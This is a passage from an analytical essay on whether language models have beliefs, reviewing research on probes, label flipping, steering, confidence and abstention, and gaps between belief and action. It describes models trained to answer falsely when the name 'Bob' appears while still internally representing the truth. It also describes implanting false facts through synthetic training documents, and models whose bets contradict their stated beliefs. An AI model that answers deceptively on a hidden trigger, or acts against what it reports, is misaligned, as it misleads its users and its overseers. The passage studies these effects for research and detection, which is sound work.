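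Kossen and colleagues dispute Wei and colleagues' conclusion that large models can override what they learned in training while small ones ignore flipped labels. In their tests, small models also responded to flipped labels, and even large models never fully overcame their earlier preferences. Accuracy alone may not show such a response, because a model can give the same answer while the probability it assigns to that answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6.

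Later studies disagree about how well small models can follow flipped labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights, using up to eight examples. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct was 92.5% accurate on film reviews with ordinary examples and 47.4% with flipped ones. The second figure is close to guessing, whereas following the flipped labels completely would have given 7.5%. Krishna Kumar also reports that no answer was both correct and in line with the flipped examples, but this would be true of any model, because an answer can't match both a label and its opposite.

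By contrast, *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all the models it tested could learn flipped labels on tasks that required understanding a text. The number of examples may explain some of the difference. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model needed many more examples to adopt flipped labels for financial news than to adopt a new persona.

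Examples that all have the same label have a much stronger effect. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) gave six models eight examples labelled "cat" and then a description of a dog. Accuracy was at most 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples included both labels. When all eight examples had the nonsense label "foo", the models gave "foo" a probability of over 92%.

Liu argues that the models compute the right answer and then override it. To test this, Liu read off the answer that each layer would give if it were the last. In Llama-3.2-1B, layers 9 to 11 favored the right answer nearly 100% of the time, but by layer 14 the rate had fallen to zero. However, Liu scored only questions whose answer was "dog", so middle layers that always ranked "dog" above "cat" would have scored just as well.

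### Models trained to answer wrongly

There is better evidence that a model can represent the right answer internally while giving a wrong one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" should accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it should call "15 + 27 = 52" true and "15 + 27 = 42" false.

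The researchers made 96 such models from eight language models and twelve datasets. They trained probes on the Alice prompts, where the model's answers were correct, and applied them to the Bob prompts. A probe that had learned to predict the model's output would follow Bob's mistakes, while one that had learned to detect the truth would still give the correct answer.

Probes on the middle layers mostly matched the truth. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes only on easy Alice questions and applied them to difficult Bob questions. The best type had an AUROC of 0.79. Probes trained on Bob's answers scored 0.53, and probes trained with the correct labels on Alice's difficult questions scored 0.87. Probes on later layers were less reliable and sometimes matched the model's wrong answers.

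These models differ from a switched classifier because their mistakes came from further training, which changed the weights. Mallen and colleagues also chose plausible errors, such as treating the largest city in a region as its capital, rather than simply reversing the answers. The models therefore had to learn a different way of answering, which a label switch does not require.

The researchers could also detect the change inside these models. They built a detector based only on the probes' normal outputs for easy Alice questions, and it distinguished difficult Bob questions from difficult Alice questions with an AUROC of about 0.95. It did worst on datasets where the models had barely learned Bob's mistakes, so it was probably detecting more than the name. This kind of detector could not show that someone had renamed a classifier's outputs.

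### When probes and outputs disagree

Probes sometimes disagree with models that nobody has trained to answer wrongly, and some researchers have compared this to lying. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) looked at how confident the probe and the model each were when they disagreed, using two older language models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

| Questions for GPT-J | Accuracy of its answers | Accuracy of the probe |
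|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, general yes-or-no questions | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| SciQ, science exam questions | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CREAK, true and false claims | 50.4% | 71.0% |

If someone had swapped the names of a model's two answers, the probe would often be confidently right while the output was confidently wrong. Such confident disagreements were rare on BoolQ and SciQ. More often, either the probe or the output was unsure, and the probes did better partly because their probabilities were better calibrated. Each did better than the other on some questions, and averaging their probabilities beat the probe alone in four of the six combinations of model and dataset.

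Confident contradictions were common only on CREAK, where GPT-J's answers were right half the time. Guessing would give the same accuracy, whereas swapped names would have pushed it below half. Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably have changed the result. They also found that further training on correct answers made GPT-2 XL's own answers more accurate than the probe on SciQ and CREAK.

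### Implanting a false fact

Mallen and colleagues' models gave false answers without losing the true ones. Changing what a model treats as true takes a different kind of training. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways of doing this:

- **Prompting:** they wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each false fact and used the most effective one.
- **Editing weights:** they used AlphaEdit, a method that changes selected weights to replace one fact with another.
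- **Synthetic documents:** they generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the false fact as true. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained the model on them.

Most of the tests used Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false facts, from plausible news stories to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. One was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. The researchers wanted to know how deeply the model held each fact, and they divided depth into generality, robustness and internal representation. These overlap with Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria for belief but don't require the belief to be accurate.

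To test generality, the researchers gave the model tasks that depended on the fact without asking about it. For cakes, these included writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimating its maintenance costs. Models trained on synthetic documents usually applied the false fact, except when it was wildly implausible. Prompted models did too, but models with edited weights often failed to apply it.

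In the robustness tests, the researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should rely on common sense. They also asked it to find errors in a text that agreed with the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the false fact, while models trained on documents usually defended it, again except for the least plausible facts. Longer reasoning made little difference in tests of a second model, Qwen3-32B.

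To test how the models represented the implanted facts internally, the researchers trained a probe on 200 ordinary true and false statements and applied it to those facts. In models trained on documents, the probe usually classified the false fact as true and the original fact as false. It often did the same in prompted models, even though those models dropped the claim under pressure. A probe's output can therefore reflect a model going along with a prompt rather than believing the claim.

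A stricter test trained probes to pick out false facts, including implanted ones, and then tried each probe on a subject left out of its training. The probes still detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but they failed on all the false news from after the model's original training data ended and on three of the five false stories about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues note that detecting a difference does not prove disbelief. The synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probes may have detected those words.

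### Telling a false belief from a changed label

The same tests can distinguish a false belief from a label switch. Suppose one copy of a model has learned that cakes bake at 450°F. In a second copy, someone has swapped "350" and "450" in the output vocabulary, and in a third, someone has swapped them in both the input and the output, as in the cipher described earlier. All three output "450" when asked for the oven temperature, but their answers to other questions should differ.

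| Test | False belief | Output exchanged | Input and output exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| How hot should the oven be for a cake? | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| How quickly do bakery ovens wear out? | Answer changes | No change | No change |
| What is 300 plus 50? | 350 | 450 | 450 |
| Is a cake recipe that says 450°F wrong? | No | Yes | No |
| Truth probe on "Cakes bake at 450°F" | True | False | True |

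A false belief about cakes affects conclusions that never mention the number, but it doesn't affect arithmetic. Exchanging the numbers affects every sum that comes to 350, while the model's other conclusions about baking stay the same. The recipe question and the probe give the same result for the false belief and the two-way exchange, so the generality tests are the most useful for telling them apart.

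The probe also needs testing on other subjects. If its outputs reverse only on cakes and it still works on geography and history, the model's beliefs about cakes have probably changed. If its outputs reverse on every subject, someone may have swapped the probe's "true" and "false" labels.

Neither an exchange of two words nor a firm belief would produce some of the results. For example, the model that learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could also identify it as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text. The model seems to have kept both versions of the law and used whichever the question brought up.

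An image classifier with three outputs can't take most of these tests, because it gives only a name for each photograph.

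## Whether belief is what guides a model's answers and actions

One proposal is that a belief is an internal state that a system acts on, whether or not that state is true. If someone walks across a bridge because they think it is safe, the belief explains the walk even if the bridge then collapses. Herrmann and Levinstein include use in this sense among their four criteria for belief. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) goes further and defines beliefs by their effect on behavior, "regardless of their correctness".

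If belief is what guides a model's answers and actions, a belief can survive a label switch. After someone renames unit 1, the unit still scores highest for cats, and that score still determines which name the program prints. The same state guides the answer as strongly as before.

But this proposal explains only why the state is still a belief, and leaves open what the belief is about. If the action determines the content, a state that now makes the program print "dog" has become a belief about dogs, whereas it is still about cats if the content is determined by causes or training. The proposal therefore has to be combined with one of the accounts of meaning.

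A network can contain information that never affects its output, so a probe's success is not enough to support the proposal. The state the probe detects should also predict what the model does, including when the model is wrong. Altering that state while keeping the input the same should change the model's behavior in a way that fits the belief. For example, a model edited to believe it is raining should recommend an umbrella. An edit that only makes the model write gibberish doesn't support the proposal.

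### Commitment and correctness

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested whether models' stated confidence is more closely related to what they do or to whether they are right. Four ordinary models answered factual questions from SimpleQA and academic questions from MMLU-Pro, both as multiple choice. Four reasoning models answered these questions and others from two harder sets, SuperGPQA and HLE.

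Each model answered a question and rated its confidence, without knowing that another decision would follow. It then saw its answer again and chose either to commit, which would show the answer to a fictitious user, or to abstain and say "I don't know". Kumaran measured how well the first rating predicted each outcome and took the difference:

$$\text{gap} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{commitment}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}.$$

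The gap averaged 0.16 over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format. Confidence computed from the models' output probabilities had no reliable gap.

Even when a model is calibrated, its confidence can predict whether it commits to an answer better than whether the answer is correct. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 0.6 confidence, of which six are right, and ten at 0.9, of which nine are right. If it commits only to answers above 0.75, its confidence predicts commitment perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The AUROC for correctness is only 0.70, a gap of 0.30, because six answers at 0.6 are right and one at 0.9 is wrong.

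Kumaran removed the part of each rating that the output probabilities could predict. In the ordinary models, the remainder of the ten-class ratings still predicted commitment (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a separate commitment signal. The result could also be explained more simply if a model overrates an answer and the same overestimate later leads it to commit. On the present proposal, that overestimate would be a false belief.

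The internal evidence is stronger. In Gemma 4 31B, one of the models, a probe of the internal state just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94. Another probe predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Kumaran then used steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's internal activity as it runs. Steering towards low stated confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had less effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained anyway.

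An earlier experiment found a much larger effect. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 3 27B on 500 questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of the questions when they lowered its confidence as far as they tried, and on 7.0% when they raised it. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%, so the extra answers were somewhat worse. But the researchers had built the steering vector by comparing cases where the model strongly preferred answering to abstaining with cases where it preferred answering only slightly. The vector may therefore have acted partly on the model's preference for abstaining rather than on its confidence.

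Abstaining also depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses $\lambda$ points and abstaining scores zero, a model with confidence $c$ should answer only when

$$c - (1-c)\lambda \ge 0, \quad\text{or}\quad c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

When a wrong answer carries a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident, and a penalty of 100 raises that threshold to 99%. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models about such penalties and found that the models almost never abstained. GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51% on HLE with penalties of 10 or more. Abstaining whenever its stated confidence was below the threshold would have raised its average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, from −0.688 to −0.004.

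The two sets of results are compatible, because models can commit more often to answers they rate highly and still fail to adjust for the stakes. The failure to abstain counts against treating stated confidence as the belief that guides the choice, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an unspoken internal probability might fit the models' decisions better.

### An expectation of success that did not affect success

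Some internal signals predict performance without seeming to guide it. In *Confidence is Not Competence*, Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) looked for signs, before a model starts writing, that it expects to solve a problem. They matched 423 maths problems that a model had solved with 423 it hadn't, with similar topics and lengths in both groups. A probe on the model's state at the end of the question told the groups apart about 70% to 75% of the time.

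They then steered the model along the probe's direction. Here are the results for two of the four kinds of problem they tested.

| Problems | Probe's estimate of success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard maths, steered towards "solved" | 0.04 → 0.97 | 8.4% → 8.4% |
| Logic puzzles, steered towards "solved" | 0.11 → 0.95 | 12.6% → 12.8% |
| Hard maths, steered towards "unsolved" | 0.94 → 0.05 | 91.3% → 91.2% |
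| Logic puzzles, steered towards "unsolved" | 0.91 → 0.08 | 89.5% → 89.7% |

Accuracy did not change. Sanyal and colleagues report that the solutions did not change, but a model could have replaced one wrong solution with another without affecting accuracy.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) describes a probe that predicted whether a model's answers to logic questions would be right, with an AUROC of 0.758, from the first 48 tokens of its reasoning. But steering the model along directions like the probe's did not improve its answers. Kirin compares the signal to a fuel gauge, which shows how much fuel a car has but doesn't drive it. If a belief is what a model acts on, this result counts against calling the signal a belief.

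The case against the signal is weaker than it looks, however. The steering vector came from the probe itself, so the change in the probe's reading was guaranteed. The probe computes $\sigma(h \cdot d + b)$, where $h$ is the model's state, $d$ is the probe's direction, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. Adding $\alpha d$ to the state gives

$$(h + \alpha d)\cdot d + b = h \cdot d + b + \alpha\lVert d\rVert^2.$$

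Any probe's estimate will rise from 0.04 to 0.97 if the last term is about 6.7, even if the model doesn't use that direction. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model's expectation changed.

Accuracy is also an odd measure of this belief's effects. A student who becomes convinced they can solve a problem may still not know how. The conviction should affect whether they attempt it, how long they keep trying and whether they ask for help. Sanyal and colleagues measured none of these, whereas the abstention experiments measured a choice that confidence should affect.

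Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) did find that a similar intervention improved accuracy. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, they steered a small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, towards treating problems as easier, and it solved more of them at every level of difficulty. But without steering, the model often repeated itself until it ran out of space, so the steering may have helped by stopping the repetition rather than by giving the model a useful belief.

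### Steering towards a particular answer

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues studied models' beliefs about the answer itself, using questions such as "George Auriol worked in London. Where did George Auriol work?", where the true answer is Paris. To see which answer was stronger inside the model, they copied its internal states into a separate run with a neutral prompt and checked whether the output named Paris or London. They defined an answer's dominance as the share of these states that produced its name.

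The dominant answer usually matched the model's final choice. The researchers also tested whether it influenced that choice. They took an internal state that encoded the answer the model had not chosen and added it repeatedly while the model reasoned. They did this with two models and two tasks, steering towards each of the two possible answers. Success rates in the eight conditions ranged from 66.7% to 85.4%, compared with 50% by chance.

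The researchers counted a success whenever the difference between the two answers' scores moved the intended way, so these figures don't measure how often the final answer changed. If Paris led London by 2 points before steering towards London and by 1.5 afterward, that would count as a success, even though the model would still favor Paris.

This experiment differs from the one on expected success in several ways.

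| | Expectation of success | Dominant answer |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers altered | The model's estimate of whether it would solve the problem | Its representation of a particular answer |
| Source of the vector | A probe's weights | One of the model's own internal states |
| When they added it | At the end of the question | Repeatedly during the reasoning |
| What they measured | Accuracy | Change in the scores of two answers |

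The two results are therefore consistent. Pushing a model towards "London" is easier than making it better at maths, and a small change in scores can count as a success without affecting accuracy.

The second result fits the proposal better because the altered state affected the action it should affect. But adding a representation of London might just make the model more likely to write "London", much as mentioning a word can bring it to mind. A neutral mention of the wrong answer did reduce the right answer's lead, though by much less than asserting the wrong answer did. When models were instructed to treat the user as authoritative, the user's false answer became more dominant. That could be obedience rather than belief, as with the prompted models in Slocum and colleagues' tests that dropped a false claim under pressure.

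### Bets that do not match stated beliefs

If beliefs guide action, a model that gives an event a 70% chance should bet that it will happen when a prediction market gives it 60%. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*. They asked seven models for the probability of events listed on the forecasting site Metaculus, then gave the models the market's probabilities and told them to bet in line with their beliefs.

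Each model bet on the side favored by its stated belief at most 79% of the time, and several strong models usually bet on the other side. Most of the models could bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin, so misunderstanding the rules of betting doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Partial trust in the market can't explain the mismatch either, because a model that moved from 70% towards the market's 60% would bet less, but still on the same side.

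When Pal and colleagues changed how they valued winnings, the direction of the models' bets stayed much the same, with a correlation of about 85% to 90%. This suggests that a stable state was probably guiding the bets. On the present proposal, that state is a better candidate for the model's belief than the probability the model reports.

A model's performance on the underlying questions poorly predicted how closely its bets matched its beliefs. The correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.64, depending on how the researchers elicited the beliefs and valued the winnings. The correlations between calibration and this match ranged from −0.46 to 0.25. With only seven models, a rank correlation needs to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the true relationship could be fairly strong or absent.

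Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, avoided relying on stated beliefs alone. A language model moved through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers used probes to estimate where the model took itself to be, and its past choices to estimate how much it valued each situation. They define the gap for an action $a$ as

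$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big],$$

where $q$ is the decoded belief about the situation $s$, $T(s,a)$ is the situation the action leads to, and $g$ is its value.

Suppose the model is 80% sure that the key is just to its left and 20% sure that it is just to its right, and reaching the key is worth 1. Going left is worth 0.8 and going right 0.2, so going right leaves a gap of 0.6. The formula doesn't include the key's true position, so a model with a false belief can still have a gap of zero.

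The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, even though the model's position became harder to decode. Reasoning seems to have brought actions closer to beliefs without making the beliefs more precise. In three examples, however, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose it anyway. The value estimates are also rough. After reasoning, they predicted only 45.2% of new actions, compared with 25% for guessing among the four moves, so some of the measured gap may come from errors in the estimates.

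### A state that always guides action and is always false

Suppose a delivery robot works in a corridor with a parcel at one end. The robot has an internal state, $p$, that seems to be its degree of belief that the parcel is on the left. It goes left whenever $p$ is above one half and right whenever $p$ is below one half. The value of $p$ always sends the robot to the wrong end, so it never finds the parcel.

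The proposal implies that the robot has a false belief every time. This seems right, as it did for the person who grew up with bad maps. If the robot had no belief about the parcel, it would be hard to explain why it heads so reliably for the wrong end.

But the robot's choices could be explained equally well by its knowing where the parcel is and wanting to avoid it. As with the model that seemed to dislike money, reversing what the robot wants would reverse its choices, and reversing its belief as well, from $p$ to $1-p$, would restore them. So even if we know that the state guides the robot perfectly, we can't tell whether the state is a false belief or a true one combined with an unexpected desire.

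We could find out by putting the parcel in front of the robot, where its position is not in doubt. If the robot picks it up, it wants the parcel, so the belief it had in the corridor was false. This test works only if the robot is right about some of what it sees. Otherwise, its choices could not settle the question, and we would have to look at how its states arose.

A state also seems to need more than control over behavior to count as a belief. An automatic door with its sensor wired backwards opens only when nobody is there. The sensor's state controls the door and is always wrong, but few people would say the door believes someone is coming. The robot is a better candidate for having beliefs if it can use the same state for different purposes, such as going left to fetch the parcel and right to avoid it.

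A two-class classifier with its labels switched is more like the door. Its internal state determines every answer, but all it does is print a name, so we can't tell from its behavior whether it has a false belief or a true one reported with the wrong word.
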